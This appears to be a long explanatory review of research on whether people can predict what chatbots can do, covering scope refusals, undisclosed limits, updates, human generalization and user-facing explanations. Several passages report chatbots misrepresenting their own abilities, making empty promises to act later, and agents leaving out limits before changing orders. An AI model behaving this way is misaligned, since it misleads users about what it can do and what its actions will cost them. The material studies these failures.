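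Reminding the model of its instructions helps it refuse disguised questions, but has a drawback similar to the capability card's. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user message telling the model to go back to its instructions before answering. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of on-topic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused far more disguised questions (93.8%), but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. A company that adds such a reminder may make its chatbot less predictable for customers who only ask about the bank.

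### Limits the chatbot leaves out

A chatbot can keep to a limit without telling the user about it. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer asks an online shop's agent to cancel a garden hose from an order that hasn't shipped. The shop can cancel only whole orders. In one run, the agent explains this and the customer decides to keep the order. In another, the agent asks why the customer wants to cancel but doesn't mention the rule, so the customer confirms without knowing that the whole order will be cancelled.

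In the second run, the agent had to write private notes before each step, a technique meant to improve its planning. The notes shown for this case don't mention the rule either. The agent had access to the rule but may have failed to take it into account, rather than working it out and not saying so.

To find out what failed conversations lacked, Li and colleagues matched 214 failed runs with private notes to successful runs of the same tasks without notes. The agents were built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and worked on retail and airline tasks. The failed runs most often lacked information that corrected a customer's mistake, such as one about the status of an order, or that set out limits on what the customer could do.

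The researchers then added the missing information to the agent's last message before the first change to an order or booking, and let the conversation continue. This corrected the first change in 11.7% of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. The final result was correct about as often with the added information (20.3%) as with the longer message (19.0%). Failing to mention limits therefore caused some of the wrong actions, but most of the failed runs also had other problems.

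Telling the agents to disclose relevant facts, limits and consequences before asking for a decision raised the success rate with private notes from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without the notes, the gains were 2.8 and 0.2 percentage points respectively. Both models are now old, a third model simulated the customers, and the study doesn't measure how often agents leave out a limit overall. But it does show why people may learn little about a service agent's rules by using it. The customer with the garden hose, for example, learns about the rule only after losing the order.

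### Claims to abilities the chatbot lacks

The WildChat chatbots that invented summaries of web pages misrepresented their abilities, mostly in a single reply. In long and troubled conversations, such false claims can become part of a story that the user and chatbot share. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o. One user came to believe that the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them.

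A language model labelled the chatbot's messages. By these labels, the chatbot misrepresented its abilities in 36.7% of messages to the average user, for instance by implying access, actions or commitments that it could not plausibly have. All 19 users received at least five such messages.

The percentage is probably much too high. When the researchers checked 20 messages for this label, the language model had applied it to 14, and most human annotators agreed with only five of those. If the same share of labels were correct throughout the logs, the figure would be about 13%. That estimate is also rough, because the sample is tiny and the annotators often disagreed about what counted. The category also covers much more than tools and reminders; in one disputed message, the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground.

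Newer models differ widely when given the same conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of these logs to other models and labelled their replies. In the conversations chosen for false claims about abilities, GPT-5.4 made such claims in 5.1% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 19.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.9% and Grok 4.20 in 66.3%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had made false claims, and each model had to continue a conversation that already contained some. The labels have the same weakness as before, although a different language model applied them. Comparing the models is more informative than any one percentage, since they all received the same messages and the same judge assessed their replies. A user who has learned to trust what one chatbot says about itself has little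 reason to trust what another says about itself.

### When an update changes the scope

A user who has learned a chatbot's scope correctly can be wrong about it after an update. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) studied this problem in systems that advise a person on decisions. It measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version still gets right, and showed that an update can make the system more accurate while making the person and system together perform worse.

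Suppose the bank's chatbot answers 80 of 100 common questions correctly, and a customer has learned which ones. After an update it answers 90 correctly, including 72 of the original 80 and 18 of the 20 it used to get wrong. Its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. But the customer now trusts eight wrong answers, and still avoids or double-checks 18 questions that the chatbot now answers correctly.

An update can also add a tool or change how a chatbot describes itself. In Tang and colleagues' test, every promise to act later was empty when the chatbot had no tools. Adding a scheduler cut the share of promises that failed only because the chatbot could not act at a later time from 54.8% of all promises to 0.2%. But 32.1% of promises were still empty because they needed something else, such as email or memory. A customer who noticed that reminders now worked might reasonably start to believe the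 chatbot when it said "I'll remember that for next time", which would still be false.

Newer GPT models don't always describe their abilities more accurately. In the conversations that Moore and colleagues replayed, the share of replies with false claims about the model's own abilities rose from 26.6% with GPT-4 Turbo to 36.9% with GPT-4o and 39.7% with GPT-4.1, then fell to 5.1% with GPT-5.4. Someone who judged ChatGPT by an earlier version could have trusted its claims about itself too much in 2024 and too little in 2026.

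Even a change of setting can alter how often a chatbot refuses off-topic questions. In Lei and colleagues' test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model refused 96.5% of plain off-topic questions when it answered directly, but only 37.9% when it reasoned first. The 30-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 81.9% to 99.5% with reasoning. A company could make a change like this to improve answers to hard questions, and its customers would have no way to guess how the chatbot's other behaviour would change.

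### Published rules for behaviour

Some companies publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These are the closest thing users have to an official statement of what a chatbot will refuse. But they are written for models used in many products, and businesses that build on those models can restrict them further. A bank's customer could not learn from either document whether the bank allows its chatbot to recommend shares.

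The documents also describe what a company intends, and a model may not follow them. The instructions in *OffTopicEval* were much shorter and more specific than either document and included examples of what to refuse, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku still answered most of the plain questions it had been told to turn away. Specific rules can work well with newer models. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added rules to each request about whose files, services and other items three coding agents could change, and in which environment. The agents attempted nothing outside those limits in 384 runs. This result may not hold for a document like the Model Spec, because a general principle leaves more to interpretation than a rule about who owns an item.

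### Which limits a user can predict from

Users can predict a chatbot's behaviour most reliably when it lacks the tool a task requires. A chatbot without a scheduler can never send a reminder, and no instruction, disguised request or long conversation can change that. The prediction will be wrong only if the company has added a scheduler since the user last checked.

The presence of a tool supports a weaker prediction. When a scheduler was available, the open-weight models used it in 54.8% of their responses, although it could have fully handled about two-thirds of the requests. GPT-6.1 Sol used it in 34.8%, and when it didn't, it had often asked a question first. A customer who knows that the bank's chatbot has a scheduler knows that it can set a reminder, but needs some sign from outside the conversation, such as an entry in the app's list of reminders, to know that it has set one.

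Users can predict which questions a chatbot will answer from its assigned subject if the model follows instructions well and the question is clearly inside or outside that subject. Users rarely know how well the model follows instructions, and they may have to find out by asking an off-topic question. One refusal is limited evidence, because the same model may answer such a question later in a long conversation.

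Permissions that exist only as instructions are likely to behave in the same way. A bank that forbids its chatbot to recommend shares relies on the same mechanism as one that forbids it to discuss tax. If the bank also removes the chatbot's access to the trading system, users can predict that it will not buy shares for them as safely as they can predict the effect of a missing scheduler. Whether it recommends shares still depends on the model.

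## How well people predict where a chatbot will succeed

A bank customer may know that the bank's chatbot has the right tools to answer a question and is allowed to answer it, but not whether the answer will be correct. Most people judge this from answers they have already seen. A customer who saw the chatbot explain a card's annual fee correctly may also trust it with a question about foreign payments.

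### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. Let *f* be a language model, *x* a question it has not yet answered, and *x′* a question the person has seen it answer. The person starts with a belief *b*(*x* | *f*), the probability that the model will get *x* right. After seeing the answer to *x′*, the belief becomes *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). The revision is

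Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

If a customer gives the chatbot a 60% chance of getting the foreign payment fee right, then raises that to 75% after seeing its answer about the annual fee, the revision is 15 percentage points.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Respondents recruited online rated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their rating. The survey did not name the model. The survey's 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

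Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds of the survey.

They then tested how predictable the revisions were on 492 new pairs. They measured this by AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor scores a random pair that changed people's beliefs higher than a random pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A predictor that used only whether the model had answered *x′* correctly scored 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which also used the text of the questions, reached 0.81. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways that depend on what the questions are about. But 0.81 probably overstates how predictable ordinary revisions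 are, because the researchers took two-thirds of the test pairs from the 1% rated most likely to change beliefs and the rest from the 1% rated least likely.

People seem more likely to change their minds after seeing a mistake than after seeing a correct answer. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% when the model got *x′* wrong and 32% when it got *x′* right.

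People can revise their expectations of a model in a consistent way and still be wrong. Respondents became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after seeing it calculate an economic quantity, but the model, Llama-2, got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly worked out which positions three football players held after they swapped places, but failed an almost identical problem.

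### Why a more capable model can do worse

A model's usefulness depends partly on which questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues write *h*(*x* | *f*) for the share of those questions that are *x*, and *t* for the quality of the answer, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The model's performance in use is then

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where the sum runs over all questions. A more capable model raises *t* for some questions, but it may also change *h* by encouraging people to ask questions it gets wrong.

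They illustrate this with two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A person has 100 problems: 50 in arithmetic, 30 in single-variable calculus and 20 in multivariable calculus. After seeing the weaker model fail at calculus, the person gives it only the arithmetic. After seeing the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, the person assumes it can also do single-variable calculus and gives it all 100 problems.

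| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|--|--|--|
| Problems it can solve | 50 | 70 |
| Problems the person gives it | 50 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Share correct | 100% | 70% |

The stronger model can solve everything the weaker one can, yet a smaller share of its answers are correct. Whether the person is worse off with it depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −*c*, the stronger model scores 70 − 30*c* and the weaker one 50, so the weaker model is the better choice when *c* is more than two-thirds. The value of *c* may be close to zero for homework that the person will check anyway, but it could be far above 1 for a tax return.

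To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. Each pair of questions earned a score of

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answered *x* correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the estimated belief, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A person with a given *α* should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569). At 99% it had the worst (0.379), and the small model Alpaca had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. GPT-4 presumably got *x′* right more often, which would have raised people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

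This is weaker evidence against capable models than it sounds. The researchers divided each model's score by the highest it could have achieved. With wrong answers weighted 99 to 1, the result almost exactly equals people's average doubt, 1 − *b*, that the model would answer correctly, taken over the questions it got wrong. People would thus have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. That tiny gap comes from 500 sampled pairs.

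A model's score also doesn't improve when it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose Alpaca gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and GPT-4 gets 30 wrong, and people use each model in proportion to their confidence in it. They would receive about 37 wrong answers from Alpaca and 19 from GPT-4. The test therefore suggests that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than a much weaker model's, but it doesn't suggest that they would have been safer with the weaker model.

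### Human difficulty as a guide

People also judge a chatbot by how hard its tasks would be for a person. This method works well for judging other people. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy sums and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 90% and 10%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy sum (10% against 1%), but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 50%). Failing an easy sum is therefore much stronger evidence of a weak student than failing a hard one.

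Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, which they call human projection. In their model, the difficulty a person expects a task to have for an AI system is

*λδ*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ₐ

where *δ*ₕ is its difficulty for humans, *δ*ₐ is its real difficulty for the system, and *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If a task rates 80 out of 100 for humans but 20 for the system, a person with a *λ* of 0.5 will expect 50.

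ChatGPT, using the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5, solved 82% of 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, measured by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. Difficulty for humans explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success.

For every 10-point rise in difficulty, the 222 participants who predicted another person's performance lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points, and the 911 who predicted ChatGPT's lowered theirs by 3.2. Participants gave difficulty less weight for ChatGPT than for a person, but they still relied on it, even though it didn't help predict ChatGPT's performance on these problems. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

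Feedback did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether a human or an AI system should attempt a problem, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. Some participants saw an AI with a name and a typewriter effect, described in the active voice. By the end, 55% of them had chosen the best policy and 34% used the AI for everything. Among those who saw it presented as a neutral "black box", 73% had chosen the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and because the researchers changed several features at once, it is unclear which one mattered.

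Projection can also make people give up on a good chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were stranger. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to install one, or a stranger mistake by recommending baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind, 39% chose a link to Dewey over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind.

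Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned away from it may have missed good advice. But they had seen only failures that the researchers had chosen. Someone who knows nothing else about a chatbot could reasonably see advice about baby food as a worse sign than advice about fitting the seat.

### Where difficulty does help

How hard a question is for people can help predict whether a chatbot will answer it correctly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They estimated each question's difficulty from how often people expected the average person to fail it. As difficulty rose, every model gave fewer correct answers.

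The range of tasks probably explains much of the difference from Dreyfuss and Raux's result. The additions in this study had between one and 100 digits, whereas the school problems covered a narrower range of difficulty. A customer can sensibly expect a chatbot without a calculator to do worse on 100-digit sums than on two-digit ones, but may learn nothing from one school problem being somewhat harder than another.

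Even when a chatbot does better on easier questions, there may be no level of difficulty at which its answers are safe to leave unchecked. The models in the Nature study solved some very hard problems but failed some very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

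The more advanced models also declined to answer much less often. GPT-4 almost never declined, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Models did not reliably decline more often as questions became harder, so users could not count on a refusal to warn them that a question was hard. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, and these people often accepted wrong ones. They made few such mistakes only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are usually simple to check.

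These results describe old models that did not use outside tools or the longer reasoning of later systems. A chatbot that does sums with a calculator is unlikely to do much worse with 100-digit numbers than with two-digit ones. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar failures in later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problem persisted in those models, but not how common it was.

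Newer studies suggest that human judgements of difficulty only partly predict where a model will succeed. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence ratings did not separate good predictions from bad ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured difficulty by estimating a model's chance of success from its internal activity before it wrote an answer. In mathematics and programming, the resulting pattern of difficulty was specific to each model, differed systematically from human judgements, and changed with the settings used to generate answers.

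Both findings can be true, since expert ratings can be informative and still miss what is peculiar to one model. These ratings help the average user less, because people often ask a chatbot about subjects they know little about, where they can't judge how hard a question is even for a person.

### Success within a subject area

Users might learn which subjects a chatbot is good at. A bank customer who gets three correct answers about loans may trust a fourth. People seem to generalise even more broadly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

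Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how far a language model's success on one task carries over to related ones. They used 31 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport, where each row might describe a patient or a bank customer. The model had to predict one column from the others without any examples of correct answers. One task was to predict from a bank's records which customers would accept a savings offer. The researchers created 316 tasks in total by also choosing other columns to predict.

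They again used AUC, this time to measure how well the model ranked customers who accepted the offer above those who did not. Within many of the datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 on some columns and below 0.5 on others. Only 19% of the variation in the model's scores was between datasets, and the other 81% was between tasks in the same dataset. Average success on the other columns also predicted success on the column of interest poorly.

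The model may still have had areas of strength, because some columns are hard for any method to predict. For example, GPT-4o-mini might score 0.90 on one column and 0.55 on another, while a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers scores 0.95 and 0.58. GPT-4o-mini would then reach about 95% of the trained model's score on both columns, so it would be about equally skilled at both tasks despite its very different raw scores. When Ren and colleagues compared scores this way, the dataset explained 53% of the variation.

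The 53% suggests that language models have relative strengths in some domains. The 19% matters more to a person who needs a correct prediction, because a score can be close to the best possible and still be poor.

Ren and colleagues' findings may not apply to ordinary questions to a chatbot. They studied outcomes that the data can't fully determine, since two customers with identical records may respond differently to the same offer. A question about an annual fee has a definite answer, and if the bank's chatbot can look up the fee for one card, it can probably look it up for another. The study also used four models from 2023 and 2024. It gives good reason to test each prediction task separately, but weaker evidence about whether a chatbot that answers one question about loans will answer the next.

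The spread of the model's probabilities was a better guide to its performance than the subject of the task. If the model gave nearly the same probability to every row, it usually predicted poorly. GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 across all tasks. A company can check the spread before it has any correct answers, but the check needs many predictions, so a customer with a single question can't use it.

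### Carlini's forecasting game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a website by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, lets people test how well they can predict GPT-4's success. Players see a question and enter the probability that the model, as it was at its launch, will answer it correctly. The first question is to name the capital of France. Others involve drawing a flag, choosing a chess move or solving a crossword clue.

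The game scores players by log loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. A player who enters 90% loses 0.11 if GPT-4 succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. Someone who enters 50% loses 0.69 either way.

A results page from Carlini lists other players' average loss on each of 28 questions. The mean across questions is 1.40, about twice the 0.69 a player would get by always entering 50%. The average loss was below 0.69 on only two questions, one about the capital of France and one in integral calculus.

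The players' poor scores could come largely from overconfidence, even if they were usually right about whether GPT-4 would succeed, because log loss penalises confident mistakes severely. A player who always gives 99% to one outcome and is right 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or about 1.39. This explanation would fit with *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), which cites the game as evidence that people only marginally beat random guessing.

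GPT-4's performance is harder to predict in the game than in everyday use, because Carlini invites visitors to submit questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and a result is surprising when people predict it badly. If most of the 28 questions had been as easy as naming the capital of France, players would have scored very well. The players also chose to take part, so they probably knew more about language models than most users, though some may have clicked through without much thought.

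Carlini warns on the site that the questions are about a 2023 model and that newer models probably behave very differently. The game is good evidence that informed people could be badly overconfident about the original GPT-4 on unusual tasks. It can't show how often bank customers misjudge a current chatbot on ordinary tasks.

### Predicting success with formal methods

Computer programs can also predict whether a language model will answer correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such a program an assessor. It learns from a model's past successes and failures, then estimates the chance of success on a new question without seeing the model's answer.

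PredictaBoard includes simple assessors that use only the text of a question to predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. The researchers trained them on the results of 41 language models on a difficult multiple-choice exam. Most performed close to chance, and the best had an AUC near 0.7. They did even worse on a different set of tasks.

An assessor is useful if it can identify enough questions on which the model is reliable. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a user can tolerate errors in 10% of the answers. The assessor ranks the questions by the model's predicted chance of success, and the user rejects the lowest-ranked ones. If the model answers 63 of the top 70 correctly, the user can keep those 70 and stay within the limit. PredictaBoard calls the share of questions kept, here 70%, the predictably valid region. For its best pairs of models and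 assessors, this region was fairly large with a 20% error limit but far smaller with a 10% limit.

We can't conclude that these assessors beat people, because the game and the exam used different questions and scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a comparison with human predictors as future work. But the assessors had a large advantage over ordinary users, since they could learn from thousands of a model's graded answers. Most of them still did poorly, which suggests that the wording of a question, at least as these programs represented it, contains only limited clues to whether a model will succeed.

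### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

More detailed information about each question can improve prediction. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes what each question requires using 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to a top category of 5 or more. Eleven measure general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure knowledge of different fields. The other two measure how unusual the question is (atypicality) and how much work it involves (volume).

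A question can be demanding on one scale and not on another. In one psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The method then works as follows:

1. A language model rates the demands of each question, using written instructions that people can also follow.
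2. The model under study answers 16,108 rated questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot how its success rate changes as demands rise, and summarise the curve as an ability level. Together, the levels form an ability profile.
4. An assessor learns how the ratings relate to the model's past successes and failures, and uses this to estimate its chance of success on a new question.

With four scales for simplicity, suppose a model's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The profile predicts failure because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. The model's strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this.

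A formula from the statistics of human testing shows how such a gap can become a probability. In one simple version, the chance of success on a single scale is

1 / (1 + *e*^(demand − ability))

For the second scale, this gives 1/(1 + *e*²), or about 12%. For the third, where ability exceeds demand by 3, it gives about 95%. The assessor in *General Scales* learns the relationship from data instead of assuming this formula, and can use all the scales together.

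The scales also show why a task can be hard for reasons unrelated to its subject. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The ten sums need no more mathematical ability than one, but their volume is higher. A customer who has seen the bank's chatbot add up two payments correctly may not realise that it is more likely to make a mistake on a whole month's statement.

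Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that assessors using these ratings predicted success better than those using only the question's text, especially on new kinds of tasks. They also found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering did better on scales such as logical reasoning. A new version of a chatbot can therefore improve a great deal on some kinds of questions and hardly at all on others, so a user who judges it by one kind will misjudge how well it handles the rest.

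Few users would rate a question on 18 scales before asking it, and they would also need the ability profile of the model in their product. The method is more practical for a company, which could send difficult questions to a different model or to an employee.

### Asking the model how well it will do

A customer could ask the chatbot whether it can answer a question correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this approach on 1,140 programming tasks. Models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families first estimated their chance of success on each task and then, separately, attempted it. All of them overestimated how often they would succeed, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they could not, so a low estimate is still a useful warning. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for this test, because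 a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

A model's internal activity can predict whether its answer will be correct better than its stated confidence does. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity after a model had processed a question but before it began to answer. They trained a simple statistical tool on recordings from general trivia questions to predict whether the answer would be correct. The tool did better than the model's stated confidence and also worked on other sets of factual questions.

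A customer in the bank's chat window can't see this internal activity. If the bank has access to it, the bank could use it to flag questions that its chatbot will probably get wrong. Without such a flag, the customer can judge only from what the chatbot says and how it has answered before.

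## Whether telling users the scope makes behaviour easier to predict

A bank could tell customers what its chatbot can do instead of leaving them to work it out from its answers. They would then know more about the chatbot, but they might not predict its behaviour any better. To find out, researchers need to tell some people about a system, tell others nothing, and compare how the two groups perform. Psychologists ran experiments like this on simple machines long before people had chatbots.

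### When knowing how a device works helps

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a control panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. Half of the participants learned ten procedures by rote. The other half first learned how the device supposedly worked. In this explanation, it fired the "phaser bank" of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the main switch through an energy booster to two accumulators, and a selector connected one of these to the phasers. This group then learned the same ten procedures.

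The people who knew the story learned the procedures faster, remembered them better a week later and carried them out faster, typically by about 20%. They also found many more shortcuts. For example, the procedure for a broken booster was to select an accumulator and press its button before reporting a fault. Someone who knew the story could see from the booster's unlit indicator that no energy would reach either accumulator, and report the fault straight away.

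In a second experiment, participants worked out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the story reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time. The others mostly used trial and error, and reached similarly correct procedures with much more effort.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use the knowledge to infer what to do. The knowledge can be superficial, and in their study it was fictional. Kieras added in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that information about a system's overall function and general principles is not important. By this standard, a chatbot that introduces itself as "your banking assistant" gives the customer very little to reason from, unlike one that says "I only run when you send me a message."

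A similar explanation may help chatbot users less than the experiment suggests. The control panel followed fixed rules, but a language model may not follow its instructions, so a customer can reason correctly from them and still predict wrongly. The group with the story also spent extra time studying the device before the procedures began.

### A recipe agent that explains what it can do

Reimann and colleagues ran a similar test with a conversational agent that helped people choose a recipe from a database. Each participant had three spoken conversations with it. When something went wrong, the basic version said it hadn't understood and asked the person to try again. The other version explained itself instead. If a person asked for something it couldn't do at that point, it told them what it had understood and what it had expected. If they added three ingredients one at a time, it mentioned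 that they could name several at once.

After each conversation, participants were asked whether the agent had each of six capabilities, four real and two not. The alignment score counted 1 for each correct answer, −1 for each wrong one and 0 for "I do not know", so it could range from −6 to 6. The researchers recruited 56 people and analysed the results of 52, with 26 in each group.

| After conversation | Score, basic agent | Score, explaining agent | "I do not know", basic agent | "I do not know", explaining agent |
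|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.38 | 37 of 156 | 26 of 156 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.46 | 28 of 156 | 20 of 156 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 3.73 | 16 of 156 | 13 of 156 |

Both groups learned from using the agent, but the explanations made no significant difference to their scores. The average number of correct answers out of six rose from about 3.6 to 4.5 with the basic agent, and from about 3.7 to 4.6 with the agent that gave explanations. In the basic group, nearly all of the gain came from people answering "I do not know" less often, and the number of wrong answers barely fell.

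The study was too small to detect a moderate benefit. The researchers calculated that 52 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. That is correct for comparing the same people at two points in time, but with two separate groups of 26 the chance is only about 30%. They would have needed about 100 people in each group. Still, the results make a large benefit unlikely. The final scores differed by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 1.3, and even the upper end of that interval is less than the 2 points gained by turning one wrong answer into a right one.

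Reimann and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter most when people use an agent only once, since repeated use teaches them much the same things. Their data don't support this, because the group that heard the explanations scored slightly lower after the first conversation.

### What the questionnaire missed

People who used the explaining agent talked to it in longer sentences, averaging 5.6 words compared with 4.8 in the other group, a significant difference. The researchers think these people used the agent more efficiently and may have learned what it could do without realising it.

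A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire didn't cover what the agent had taught. Its six items came from a list of functions such as filtering by cuisine or suggesting a random recipe. The list did not include naming several ingredients at once, which was the feature the agent pointed out when someone added ingredients one at a time. A person could have learned this and spoken in longer sentences as a result, without scoring higher on the questionnaire.

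The agent may also have misled participants about what it could do. It used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase its replies, and these sometimes repeated a request it couldn't fulfil. When someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, it could filter for carrots but not for the season, yet its reply might mention both. One questionnaire item was about filtering by season, so a participant who believed this reply would have lost a point.

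Missing capabilities were also the hardest to learn about. Of the 140 "I do not know" answers, 111 were about the two capabilities the agent lacked. One participant had asked it to read a recipe aloud and it hadn't, but was still unsure whether it could, because it often misunderstood speech. Another thought it could probably filter by season because it could filter by mealtime. A third assumed it could because the questionnaire asked about it.

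These problems would also affect a bank that explained its chatbot's limits only after something had gone wrong. A customer whose reminder request fails might blame their wording and try again. Customers whose conversations go smoothly would get few explanations, although they might have wrong ideas about requests they haven't tried.

### Explaining before or after a problem

In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) had people order food from a robot waiter to compare explanations given at different times. They recruited 120 participants and analysed data from 113. One version of the robot began by warning people that it might have trouble understanding them. It asked them to repeat themselves if that happened and said it worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation. Another version explained what it had understood only after it detected a problem,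 and a third just apologised.

People enjoyed talking to the robot that explained itself at the start more than the one that apologised (3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.34), and were more willing to use it again. They also said more to it, averaging 4.6 words per turn in the first conversation compared with 3.9. The robot that explained itself after problems did not score significantly better than the one that apologised. It could explain only the problems it detected, so it said nothing when it failed to hear someone. In a sample of ten conversations with each version, this version also misunderstood people more often than the others did.

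These findings do not show that people could predict the robot's behaviour. The researchers asked them to rate the statement "I feel like I understand the robot's behavior", but left this item out of their main analysis and did not test anyone's knowledge. People may also have spoken in longer turns because the robot greeted them in several full sentences, which could have encouraged them to answer in full sentences. Prior experience could also have contributed, since only three of the 37 people who heard the early explanation were completely unfamiliar with social robots, compared with 11 of the 40 who had the apologetic robot.

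The recordings contain better hints that the early explanation helped. In the lowest-rated conversations, people who had heard the explanation would repeat themselves when the robot didn't respond, though often with visible frustration, while people with the apologetic robot looked confused and waited. In ten sampled conversations per version, the apologetic robot eight times missed the beginning of what someone said because they spoke too soon. This never happened with the robot that explained itself first. The numbers are small, but they suggest that warning people about one specific weakness can help them recognise it when it occurs.

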